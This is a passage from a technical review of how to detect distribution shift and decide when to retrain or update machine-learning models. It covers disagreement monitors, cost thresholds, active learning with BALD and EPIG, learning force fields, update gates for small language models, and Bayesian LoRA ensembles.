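D3M usually did better than the deep ensemble and somewhat worse than Detectron, but its detection rate varied widely between training runs. Over ten runs on the heart-disease task, the standard deviation was 19 percentage points with batches of 10 patients, 28 with 20 and 33 with 50. Larger batches largely solved this problem, and with 200 inputs D3M detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on all three tasks.

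A hospital should expect lower detection rates than these. For each batch size, Nguyen and colleagues looked for settings that gave few false alarms and a high detection rate on the shifted data. An operator would not have that data in advance. They also counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. An operator could apply this filter using held-out familiar cases, but might have to train several monitors to find one that passes.

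Their largest test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days from about 900 features, such as laboratory results and diagnoses. A model trained on admissions up to mid-2017 lost little or no accuracy on later patients up to 2021, and D3M correctly raised few alarms. A second experiment trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures that included patients over 85. Accuracy fell as the share of older patients grew, and all the methods detected the change. Mortality was 0.8% in the younger group and 7.8% in the older one, so this shift was much easier to detect than a gradual change in practice would be.

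### What the disagreement guarantee covers

Nguyen and colleagues also prove guarantees for an idealised D3M that can search every model with a low error on familiar data. They assume two classes and a fixed rule for the correct answers. If that rule is among the candidate models, disagreement must rise when the deployed model's error rises, because the deployed model then disagrees with the rule more often.

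The converse, that more disagreement means more errors, would prevent alarms on harmless shifts. The proof of it assumes that the probability of any event changes by at most $\kappa$ between the old and new data, and that disagreement rises by at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a model's error on familiar data. But disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability can rise by at most $\kappa$. Both conditions can therefore hold only if $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are zero. The proof thus gives no assurance that an alarm means more errors, and the evidence that D3M avoids alarms on harmless shifts comes from experiments such as the one with later hospital patients.

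The idealised monitor can also miss a harmful shift. If the deployed model already had a high error before the shift, many alternative models fit the familiar data about as well, and they may disagree with it more on that data than on the new data. The disagreement on the new data then looks normal, and collecting larger batches doesn't help. A more accurate deployed model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives can match its accuracy.

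### A retraining threshold from costs

Even a reliable alarm would not be enough to justify retraining, because retraining costs money and may introduce new errors. The decision has four possible outcomes, and the model's current running costs can serve as the baseline for comparing them.

| | No harmful shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 0 | $B$ |
| Retrain | $C$ | $R$ |

$C$ is the loss from retraining needlessly, including staff time, computing and the risk that the new model is worse. $B$ is the loss from leaving the model in place after a harmful shift. $R$ is the total loss from retraining after a real shift, including errors made before the new model is ready and errors it fails to fix.

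Let $p$ be the probability that a harmful shift has occurred. Retraining costs $(1-p)C + pR$ on average, and keeping the model costs $pB$. Retraining is cheaper when

$$(1-p)C + pR < pB, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B + C - R}$$

This holds as long as $R$ is less than $B$. Otherwise retraining does not pay even if the shift is certain.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, recommends the simpler rule of retraining when $p > C/B$. The general formula reduces to this when $R = C$, meaning that retraining costs the same either way and removes the whole loss from the shift. Katz describes a model that costs about \$1,000 to retrain and loses \$500 each day its forecasts are out of date. If a shift would otherwise go uncorrected for ten days, $B$ is \$5,000 and the simpler rule gives a threshold of 20%.

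If collecting data and retraining takes three days, the company loses \$1,500 in the meantime, so $R$ is \$2,500 and the threshold rises to $1{,}000/3{,}500$, or 29%. If the new model also has only an even chance of fixing the problem, the company can expect to lose half of the remaining \$3,500, which raises $R$ to \$4,250 and the threshold to 57%. If the chance of a fix is below 29%, the company should not retrain even when it is sure that a harmful shift has occurred.

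An alarm has to be converted into a probability before an operator can use this rule. Suppose a harmful shift is present at one in 20 checks, and the monitor detects 74% of such shifts with a false-alarm rate of 10%, as D3M did with 50 photographs. After one alarm,

$$p = \frac{0.05 \times 0.74}{0.05 \times 0.74 + 0.95 \times 0.10} = 0.28$$

The simple rule would favor retraining, but the rule that allows for three days of delay would narrowly favor waiting. A second alarm on a new batch would raise the probability to 74% if the two alarms were independent evidence. However, two alarms from the same trained monitor are not fully independent, because a poorly trained monitor may repeat its mistake.

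The starting probability matters as much as the monitor. Katz suggests raising it around known events, such as a product launch or a price change. A hospital could do the same when it installs a new scanner, and evidence that would be too weak in an ordinary month might then justify retraining.

Most of the signals that Katz recommends for updating the probability depend on recent outcomes. They include the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, its calibration, and its errors for particular groups of cases. Some changes show up earlier. For example, a hotel forecaster might see that the share of bookings made at least 30 days ahead has fallen from 60% to 40% before final demand is known. But a retailer needs recent sales figures to see that a new competitor's frequent promotions have weakened the effect of the retailer's own discounts. Katz's article uses these examples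 as illustrations and doesn't test the rule on data.

### Forecasting the value of a new model

The cost rule treats retraining as a single choice, but waiting a month may be better than retraining today and again next month. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, plan over several periods. They measure the price of one retraining, $\alpha$, relative to the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a hospital reads 500 scans a month and each error costs \$100, retraining for \$5,000 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.1. The aim is to minimise

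$$\alpha \times (\text{number of retrainings}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\text{error rate in period } t)$$

Their method estimates the error rates of models that nobody has trained yet:

1. Train models on several past periods, and record how each performed on its own period and on later ones.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error rate from when the model was trained, when it is used, the time between the two, and how much the data have changed.
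3. Put a probability distribution around each forecast.
4. Simulate the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, and choose the option with the lower 95th percentile.

The uncertainty here is about the forecast error rate, not the deployed network's weights, so the method works with any kind of model. Most of the experiments used boosted decision trees, and one used pretrained image networks to recognise animals.

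On the electricity data, the method adjusted to the cost of retraining, which ADWIN could not do. The table compares it with ADWIN at a sensitive setting, with CARA (an earlier method that also considers costs), and with the best schedule in hindsight. Each cell gives the average number of retrainings, then the total cost.

| Method | Expensive retraining ($\alpha = 0.9$) | Cheap retraining ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
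|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.17, 3.32 | 1.17, 2.39 |
| CARA | 0, 2.78 | 0.33, 2.73 |
| Forecasting method | 0.1, 2.69 | 2.5, 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0, 2.68 | 5.6, 1.93 |

Averaged over a range of prices, the forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the seventh, flight delays. The forecasting method's cost was much lower than the next best method's on the animal photographs (3.05 against 3.74), but barely lower on fake reviews and game reviews. ADWIN monitored the distribution of labels in this study, so the results don't show whether forecasting also beats an alarm based on the network's uncertainty.

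Regol and colleagues separately tested how much the uncertainty in step 4 helps. Using the 95th percentile instead of the median lowered the cost by between 0.3% and 4% on five of six datasets and raised it by less than 1% on the electricity data. Most of the method's benefit therefore came from forecasting performance and counting the cost of retraining, and less came from caution about the forecasts.

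The forecaster needs many more labels than an alarm does. The main experiments began with eight labelled datasets from successive periods and a model trained on each, and the forecaster then received new labels after every period. A hospital that has updated its model every quarter for two years might have a similar history if it kept the old versions, but one that has just bought a scanner does not.

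Before building any forecaster, an operator can check whether retraining could be worthwhile. Let $L$ be the largest change in any period's error rate from using a model trained one period later. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule over $T$ periods contains at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings. With eight periods, an $\alpha$ of 0.9 and an $L$ of one percentage point, this bound is negative, so the operator should keep the model.

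### Recalibrating before retraining

Some shifts distort a model's probabilities but leave its ranking of cases mostly intact. An operator can then recalibrate the model without training a new one. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, included this option in a study of 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. A model predicted which borrowers would default, and at the end of each year from 2010 a policy could recalibrate the model, retrain it, do both, or do nothing.

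Recalibration used the previous year's outcomes to map the model's scores to more accurate probabilities without changing the borrowers' ranking. It cost one unit, and retraining on the previous three years cost five. A selective policy compared each year's loans with those of recent years. It did nothing if the loans had changed little, recalibrated after a moderate change if calibration was poor, and retrained after a large change.

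In the table, AUROC measures how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

| Policy | Mean AUROC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
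| Selective policy | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration gave nearly the same calibration error as yearly retraining at a fifth of the cost, but it could not improve the model's ranking. The selective policy, which retrained once and recalibrated twice, achieved about three fifths of yearly retraining's gain in AUROC but little of its gain in calibration. Those three actions should total seven cost units, not the reported 12. The initial training may account for the difference.

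Rahman and Tabassum emphasise the selective policy's low volatility, but the evidence for this advantage is weak. They chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, and the 95% intervals for the volatility of all four policies overlap. Volatility is also a questionable target, because it counts improvements as well as declines, and a model that was equally bad every year would have a volatility of zero.

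The policy needs each year's outcomes before the next decision. This is optimistic for loans, since a borrower may default years after receiving the money. A hospital that learns the correct referral within a few months could use such a policy more easily. The hospital could also replace the comparison of inputs with an uncertainty monitor, although this study did not test one.

### When an alarm does not call for retraining

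Retraining at the wrong time can make a model worse. In one data stream that Baier and colleagues tested, a network predicted air pollution from chemical sensors while the weather changed with the seasons. Its average error was 1.17 without retraining, 1.15 with retraining after uncertainty alarms, 1.23 with evenly spaced retraining and 1.38 with random timing. The error was 1.39 when retraining followed alarms from ADWIN, even though ADWIN had access to every true label and detected changes in the model's actual error. Recent data may be a poor guide to the next season, so retraining can increase error even after a correctly detected change.

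Retraining helped little on other streams. Winter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network 43 times on the webcam images, which could require labels for 43% of the stream. Its Matthews coefficient rose only from 0.532 to 0.537.

High uncertainty can also come from ambiguous images or from a software fault like the one in the liver study, and retraining is the wrong remedy for both.

A small labelled sample can help an operator judge whether retraining would work. Katz recommends fitting a lightweight "shadow" model to recent data and comparing it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does clearly better, it has learned something from the recent data that the deployed model lacks, so retraining is likely to help. If both do badly, the cause may lie in the inputs, the labels or the software. A hospital with a new scanner could label a few hundred recent scans, refit only the last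 layer of its network on half of them, and compare the two versions on the other half. If the refitted version did poorly, full retraining might still help, because a new last layer cannot recover features that the earlier layers fail to extract from the new scanner's images.

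## Choosing training data and approving the updated model

A hospital that decides to retrain its network must choose which scans its experts will label. A few well-chosen scans may improve the network more than scans picked at random. In active learning, engineers train a model on a small labelled set, score every unlabelled case by how useful its label would be, obtain labels for the highest-scoring cases, and repeat.

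### Labelling the cases that networks dispute

The best-known Bayesian score is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced. It measures how much a label $y$ for input $x$ should reduce the entropy of the posterior over weights:

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\bigl[p(w \mid D)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H\bigl[p(w \mid D, x, y)\bigr]$$

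Nobody can compute these entropies for a large network, but their difference equals the mutual information already used to measure epistemic uncertainty. Engineers can therefore calculate the difference from the predictions of an ensemble or of repeated dropout passes.

BALD is 0 for the earlier scan on which all five networks estimated a 50% chance of disease, because neither label would favor one network over another. It is 0.57 bits for the scan on which the networks gave conflicting estimates, because either label would be strong evidence against two of them. Predictive entropy is the same for both scans, so a rule that used it would give them equal priority and could waste labels on ambiguous images.

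*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) tested BALD with a dropout network on handwritten digits. Training began with 20 labelled images, and each of 100 rounds added the ten images that BALD scored highest. The table gives the number of added images needed to reach each of two error rates, averaged over three runs.

| Selection rule | 10% error | 5% error |
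|---|---|---|
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Highest predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Lowest top probability | 120 | 295 |
| Highest standard deviation across passes | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

BALD reached 5% error with 40% of the labels that random selection needed, but choosing the images whose most likely class had the lowest probability worked slightly better. Few handwritten digits are ambiguous, so ignoring the difference between noise and disagreement probably does little harm there. BALD should have a larger advantage where many images are ambiguous.

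BALD was meant to select one input at a time, with retraining after each label. Deep networks take too long to retrain that often, so engineers usually label a batch of top-scoring inputs, as *BatchBALD* (2019) explains. The batch may then include ten nearly identical scans, although labeling one would resolve most of the uncertainty about the other nine. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) found this problem on a dataset that repeats each digit with slight noise. In another image test, BALD did worse than random selection up to 2,000 examples. BatchBALD scores the batch as a whole, so a near-duplicate adds little to the total.

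### Information about the predictions that matter

A label can reveal a lot about a network's weights without improving any prediction that the hospital needs. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a Gaussian process whose covariance falls off quickly with distance. Suppose an engineer needs predictions only for inputs between 0 and 1, but collects noisy labels at 10, 20, 30, ..., 100. Each of the ten labels provides half a bit of information about the function, or five bits in total, but practically none of it concerns the values between 0 and 1. As the engineer adds more labels and places them farther out, the information BALD counts grows without limit, while the information about the values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

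Their alternative, the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), measures how much a label would reveal about the labels of future cases:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\bigl[I(y;\, y_* \mid x, x_*)\bigr]$$

Here $x_*$ is a random input of the kind the model will receive in deployment, $y_*$ is its unknown label, and $I$ is mutual information. Suppose two facts about retinal images are unknown, each with even odds. A label for a rare, damaged image would settle the first fact, so its BALD score is 1 bit. A label for an ordinary image would indicate the second with 90% reliability, so its BALD score is 0.53 bits. If future diagnoses depend only on the second fact, the EPIG scores are 0 for the damaged image and 0.53 bits for the ordinary one. BALD would therefore select the damaged image, while EPIG would select the ordinary one.

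Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on images by training a network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7, using 300 labels. The unlabelled pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, so 80% of it was irrelevant, and any other digit received the label "neither". Over 20 runs, EPIG did better than both BALD and random choice, and its lead over BALD was larger than in tests with fewer irrelevant images. In a simpler test with 100,000 points on a plane and 50 labels, BALD kept choosing extreme points and ended up doing far worse than random choice. It did worse as the pool grew, because a larger pool from the same source contains more outliers.

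EPIG needs a sample of future inputs but no labels for them, so a hospital could use recent scans from its new device. When the team had no such sample and drew target images from the pool instead, EPIG still worked well. For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because it has to compare each candidate with many target inputs.

### Force fields that learn during a simulation

Computational chemistry has the most complete working example of using a model's uncertainty to choose its training data. Chemists simulate a material by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms for about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), and repeating this many thousands of times. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces but is too slow for long simulations. A machine-learned force field predicts forces much faster,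 but it can fail when the atoms move into an arrangement unlike those in its training data.

A hospital may wait months for the right diagnosis, but a chemist's computer can run DFT on any arrangement straight away. The whole loop can therefore run without a person:

1. Train the force field on a few DFT calculations.
2. At each step of the simulation, predict the forces and estimate their uncertainty.
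3. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, move the atoms using the predicted forces.
4. Otherwise run DFT, add the result to the training data, retrain and continue.

Vandermause, Torrisi and Batzner (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, used the uncertainty of a Gaussian process to choose training data. *On-the-fly machine learning force field generation* (2019) describes a similar method that compares the largest Bayesian error among the atoms with a threshold, since a single bad force can spoil a simulation. The program sets the threshold automatically from the errors it estimates just after each retraining.

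Callsen, Lee and Chou (2026), in *Dynamically training machine-learning-based force fields for strongly anharmonic materials*, found that this automatic threshold collects many redundant examples. Their force field is a linear model, not a neural network, so its posterior has an exact formula. For one force component, the variance of the prediction is

$$\sigma^2 = \beta^{-1} + a^{\top}\Sigma\, a$$

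where $\beta^{-1}$ is the noise, $a$ describes the positions of the atoms and $\Sigma$ is the remaining uncertainty about the model's coefficients. The square root of the last term is the Bayesian error. The program runs DFT when this error exceeds three times its average over the previous 1,000 steps.

For boron arsenide, a 500,000-step simulation produced a training set of 81 structures, while the older rule needed 105 to reach the same Bayesian error. Tin selenide, whose atoms move in more complicated ways, needed 314. Its force field then ran for more than 500,000 steps without retraining, whereas force fields with fixed training sets had failed within a few thousand. A relative threshold can miss a slow rise in the error, because the average rises too. In principle, the error could double every 1,000 steps without triggering a DFT calculation.

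Some workflows set an upper threshold as well as a lower one:

| Uncertainty | Action |
|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Continue with the predicted forces |
| Between the thresholds | Run DFT and train on the result |
| Above the upper threshold | Discard the structure and return to an earlier one |

Extreme uncertainty often means the simulation has already gone wrong, for example by pushing two atoms into each other. DFT may fail on such a structure, and any result would be of little use because the structure never occurs in nature. But if the upper threshold is too low, the program will also discard real but rare events such as chemical reactions.

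An uncertainty threshold that works for small systems may not work for large ones. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) trained an ensemble on ice with up to 288 atoms and tested it on ice and water with up to 1,728. The highest per-atom uncertainty rose with system size, and so did the error in the force on that atom. A larger system has more places where an unusual arrangement can occur, so the same threshold will stop its simulation more often.

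Rensmeyer, Kramer and Niggemann (2025), in *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials*, replaced the arbitrary threshold with a limit on the error in the predicted energy. They started from large pretrained networks and used a prior centred on those networks' weights. After each DFT calculation, they sampled eight networks from the new posterior. The program ran DFT whenever the estimated chance that the error exceeded the limit was above 5%.

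With a limit of 0.5 kilocalories per mole, a simulation of an ethanol molecule used 65 DFT calculations, all but two of them in the first half. The team then checked 150 random structures from the whole run and found one error above the limit. The typical error was 0.14, compared with 0.96 for the pretrained network. The program also ran DFT more often during rare events, such as one kind of transition between the molecule's shapes that took up 5% of the first three picoseconds but accounted for 16% of the calculations in that period.

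### How well disagreement tracks force errors

These successes depend on uncertainty rising where the predicted forces are wrong. *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025) tested networks with several output layers that share most of their weights. Disagreement between the outputs correlated well with force errors, even in a large pretrained model, though the correlation was weaker than in models built for one material. The test included 10,000 structures from outside the training distribution.

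Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, found that uncertainty estimates were much less reliable farther from the training data. They trained networks on diamond, graphite and graphene and built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each, one each from resampled data, dropout, random starts and snapshots of a single training run. They then calculated properties that depend on unfamiliar structures, such as the energy of a crystal as it is squeezed or stretched. The spread of the predictions often levelled off or shrank as the errors grew. If a simulation drifted this far, its uncertainty could fall back below the lower threshold, and the simulation would continue with inaccurate forces.

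*Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that ensembles have limitations when a dataset combines groups of structures that differ in complexity. Errors generally grew with the spread in Rensmeyer and colleagues' Bayesian networks, but a check of 1,800 structures of a manganese oxide found some large errors where the spread was low.

The most negative recent result concerns energies instead of forces. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) tested an ensemble of four networks on 3.76 million molecules outside the training data. The rank correlation between the networks' disagreement and their error was only 0.23. Labelling the more uncertain half of the molecules unreliable and the rest reliable was correct for 57.6% of them, while calling every molecule reliable would have been correct for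 60%. This comparison understates the ensemble's performance a little, because the method had to flag 50% of the molecules when only 40% were unreliable. Flagging half at random would have been correct 50% of the time, so disagreement carried a small amount of information about reliability.

Mehdi and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict large errors from one network's internal features, and it was right 71.6% of the time. Like the related error predictor of Lahlou and colleagues, it needs examples of past errors.

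Ensemble disagreement may be good enough for choosing training data even where it is too weak to guarantee a prediction, because a poorly chosen structure wastes one DFT calculation, while accepting a wrong prediction can ruin the simulation. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), however, reviews a test on 200,000 candidate structures from catalysis in which the best selection method used a single pretrained network to measure similarity between structures. Models trained on its choices had lower errors than models trained on an ensemble's choices, on both familiar and unfamiliar test data. The review still describes a validated ensemble as a practical option.

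### Training on confident predictions

Self-training uses uncertainty in the opposite way. The model labels new inputs itself, keeps the predictions with the lowest uncertainty and trains on them as if they were correct. This requires no expert time, but the labels contain no new information about the correct answers.

If $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicted for input $x$, the usual training loss is

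$$-\log p(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Lowering this loss requires raising the probability of $\hat{y}$, whether or not $\hat{y}$ is right. Suppose a network labels 1,000 scans with an average confidence of 96%, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Retraining on all 1,000 might raise the average confidence to 99% without correcting any of the 100 errors. Accuracy would still be 90%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would have grown from 6 points to 9. An ensemble doesn't prevent this if all its members train on the same labels, because they will agree more on the errors too.

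Self-training can work when the wrong labels are few and scattered, since correct labels for similar cases can outweigh them. It is most dangerous when the errors have a common cause, such as a mark that a new scanner prints on every image. Filtering by confidence works poorly in these conditions. On the retinal photographs from India, the single network's most confident 30% of predictions were wrong slightly more often than its predictions overall, so keeping only those would have made the labels worse. Saeed and colleagues found a more extreme case with a small language model that sorted bank customers' questions and financial news into unfamiliar categories. It was wrong on 30% to 60% of even its most confident 5% of answers.

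A system that collects true labels can fail in a similar way if uncertainty alone decides when to collect them. *Overcoming the chemical complexity bottleneck in on-the-fly machine learned molecular dynamics simulations* (2024) describes force fields whose Bayesian error estimates were unrelated to their true error in two systems. The threshold for running DFT adjusted itself during the run. After a large error appeared, the threshold rose, so the program stopped running DFT and the model could not recover. Rensmeyer and colleagues warn of the same problem and start with wide uncertainty estimates, which they narrow as evidence accumulates. In one of their materials, the typical error was about twice the networks' disagreement, so without this correction the program would have accepted too many predictions.

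An operator can also find errors that the uncertainty estimate misses by labelling a small random sample of the model's confident predictions. If 5% of such predictions are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

### What uncertainty cannot establish about an update

BALD and EPIG estimate the benefit of a label before it is known. They average over possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so the estimate can be wrong wherever the model is. They also assume that the model will be updated by Bayes' rule, but actual retraining may reach a different solution and lose accuracy on cases the old version got right. A high score is therefore a reason to obtain a label, but not evidence that the retrained model will be better.

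Lower uncertainty after retraining is not evidence either. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a scanner's brightness offset, with a prior variance of 1 and measurements that have a noise variance of 1. After $n$ measurements the posterior variance is

$$\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Nine measurements reduce the variance to 0.1. The formula contains the number of measurements but not their values, so the variance would also fall to 0.1 if a software fault had made all nine wrong. Similarly, in the linear force fields, if the noise and prior settings stay fixed, adding a structure lowers the Bayesian error or leaves it unchanged, whatever its force values. Callsen and colleagues use the Bayesian error to judge when training is complete without further DFT calculations. This saves computing time, but only a comparison with DFT forces can confirm the accuracy, and they made one for boron arsenide with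 50 test structures.

To approve an update, an operator needs labelled cases that neither the current model nor the updated one has trained on. Cases from the new setting show whether the update helps, and cases from the old setting show whether the model has become less accurate there. The operator should draw both sets at random, because cases selected by BALD or EPIG are unusual by design and accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary patients.

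### An update gate tested on language models

SHIFT-JEV, which Saeed and colleagues published in October 2026, combines deferral with a test for accepting updates. It works with language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's question to the right department. The team tested it on two small open models, the versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

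Its uncertainty scores come from a simple regression, not a Bayesian method. The regression predicts the chance of an error from one network's output, using signals such as entropy, the gap between the two most probable options and the number of options. The Learn then Test procedure certifies the threshold for deferral. With a limit of 10% on selective risk (the error rate on answered inputs), the smaller model answered 33% of inputs across nine shifted test sets, with an average error rate of 5.2%. The larger one answered 60%, with an average error rate of 6.2%. Across three training runs of each model, the error rate exceeded the limit in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger. With a limit of 5%, there was too little calibration data to certify a useful threshold, so the system deferred almost everything.

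When labelled data of a new kind arrive, the update goes through these steps:

1. Train the current model on 300 new examples, mixed with stored examples of earlier kinds.
2. Compare the half-trained and fully trained versions with the current model on 80 new examples held out from training.
3. Accept a version only if a sign test gives $p < 0.10$ and accuracy on stored old examples falls by no more than 5 points.
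4. Deploy the accepted version with the best combined accuracy on new and old examples. If neither passes, roll back to the current model.
5. Certify a new threshold for deferral on another 160 examples.

The sign test ignores examples on which both models are right or both are wrong. If the new version alone is right on $a$ examples and the current one alone on $b$, then

$$p = \sum_{k=a}^{a+b}\binom{a+b}{k}\,2^{-(a+b)}$$

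The value $p$ is the chance of at least $a$ heads in $a+b$ tosses of a fair coin. With 12 wins and 4 losses on 80 examples, accuracy rises by 10 points and $p$ is 0.04, so the update passes. With 9 wins and 5 losses, accuracy rises by 5 points and $p$ is 0.21, so the update fails. The same 5-point gain on 320 examples, with 36 wins and 20 losses, would give a $p$ of about 0.02.

The table shows the better version's gain on the 80 new examples, in percentage points over three runs, and the gate's decision.

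| New data | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' questions | 18.8 to 32.5, accepted | 10.0 to 12.5, accepted |
| More familiar data, as a control | −3.8 to 0, rejected | −2.5 to 1.2, rejected |
| Financial news | 11.2 to 15.0, accepted | 2.5 to 7.5, rejected |
| Requests to an assistant, half of them fitting no option | 17.5 to 26.2, accepted | 7.5 to 10.0, accepted |

On the smaller model, SHIFT-JEV finished with an average accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.1% for the best of five other training methods. The gate contributed only about 1.2 points of accuracy, while replaying old examples during training contributed 4.8. On the larger model, SHIFT-JEV finished at 79.9%, slightly below the other methods' 80.3% to 81.2%, because the gate rejected the update for financial news in every run. Methods that made that update reached 69% to 73% on financial news, while SHIFT-JEV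 stayed at 66%. Those gains were probably real but too small to confirm with 80 examples.

An earlier version of the gate updated the model only if its performance had dropped. Accuracy on the assistant requests had not fallen, so this version never adapted the smaller model to them, even though an update could raise accuracy by about 20 points. An alarm for rising errors would miss the same opportunity.

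The 5-point limit protects old data less than it appears to. At the first update, the gate checks only 40 stored examples, so an update can pass with a net loss of up to two. An update that broke 10% of the old cases and fixed none would pass this check 22% of the time. The sign test can also pass useless updates, with a probability of up to 10% for each of the two versions tested.

Better accuracy also did not guarantee a working gate on predictions. After its updates, the smaller model answered 56% of the bank questions correctly in one run, up from about 19%, but the system still deferred all of them because it could not certify a threshold. On the original tasks, the new threshold allowed an error rate of 11.6%, above the 10% limit. An operator should therefore retest the deferral threshold after every update, and 160 examples may not be enough.

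### Label shifts that confidence missed

Saeed and colleagues also monitored streams of news articles in which some classes suddenly became much more common. Alarms based on confidence, entropy or distance from familiar inputs detected the change in at most 1% of streams. The individual articles were no more unusual than before, and the model was just as confident about them.

A simpler test did detect the change. It compared how often the model predicted each class in the last 50 inputs with the usual frequencies. This caught 95% of the shifts with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 inputs on average. In streams without a shift, it raised false alarms in 6% with the smaller model and 10% with the larger. After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold for deferral. For the larger model and the most extreme label shift, this cut the share of streams with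 an error rate above 10% from 20% to zero.

### Planned updates to medical devices

For medical AI, a regulator may have to approve the test before the manufacturer updates the model. The US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit such a plan with its device and, once the agency has authorised it, make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

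Under the guidance, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and how the update will reach users. It should also set acceptance criteria in advance, and the manufacturer should not release an update that fails them. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty is not among these parts. A manufacturer could add one, for example to limit how many cases the new version may defer, but the update would still have to meet the performance criteria.

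## Epistemic uncertainty in large pretrained models

Training a large language model from scratch costs too much to repeat for each member of an ensemble. Developers usually pretrain one network on a huge collection of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. An affordable ensemble therefore consists of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, which can differ only in what fine-tuning changed. If the pretraining text contained the same false statement about a drug thousands of times, every copy may repeat it.

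### Ensembles with a shared start

Even fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a square matrix with 4,096 rows, it has 16.8 million entries. If $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, they have a total of 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many. The rank is 8, and the pair $A$ and $B$ is called an adapter. An operator can train several adapters and store them with a single copy of the large network.

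*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) tested ensembles of LoRA adapters. The adapters differ in their random starting values and in the order of their training examples, and either difference alone is enough to produce a working ensemble. Five separately trained adapters clearly outperformed five dropout passes, which were barely better than a single model.

It is unsettled how much starting from the same pretrained network reduces disagreement among ensemble members. Seligmann and colleagues found almost no benefit from ensembling text classifiers in their tests, and Gillis and Trappenberg got the strongest uncertainty estimates only when every member was a separate full network. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports the opposite for tasks such as classifying skin lesions and sounds, where adapters on one frozen network differed from each other more than the members of an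 ordinary ensemble did.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) found that disagreement between ensemble members shrank according to a power law as they shared a larger fraction of their training before separating. Adapter ensembles share nearly all of their training, which limits how much their members can disagree. The same limit applies to any method that explores only the region around a single trained network, such as a Laplace approximation.

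The paper also identifies an error that ensembles of equal-sized models can't reveal, because it comes from the limited capacity of models that size. As models grow, both this error and the disagreement among ensemble members fall, but disagreement falls more slowly. For example, if using larger models cuts the capacity error from 10 to 5 and disagreement from 2 to 1.4, disagreement rises from 17% to 22% of the total. Ensembles of larger models would therefore capture a larger share of epistemic uncertainty, but a smaller amount of it.

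### A posterior over the adapter

An engineer can also estimate a posterior for a single adapter instead of training several. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2023) argues that fine-tuning has more to gain from Bayesian methods than pretraining does. Pretraining uses so much data that large models are reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuning on a small dataset often makes them overconfident. Fine-tuning also needs far less computation than pretraining, so the extra computation for Bayesian methods is more manageable.

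Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter. Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion weights, needs about 6 million adapter weights at rank 8. A full curvature matrix for these would have about 36 trillion entries, so the method approximates the curvature layer by layer with products of smaller matrices. It then treats the network's output scores as a linear function of the adapter weights near their trained values. This turns the Gaussian over weights into a Gaussian over scores, which can be sampled without running the network again.

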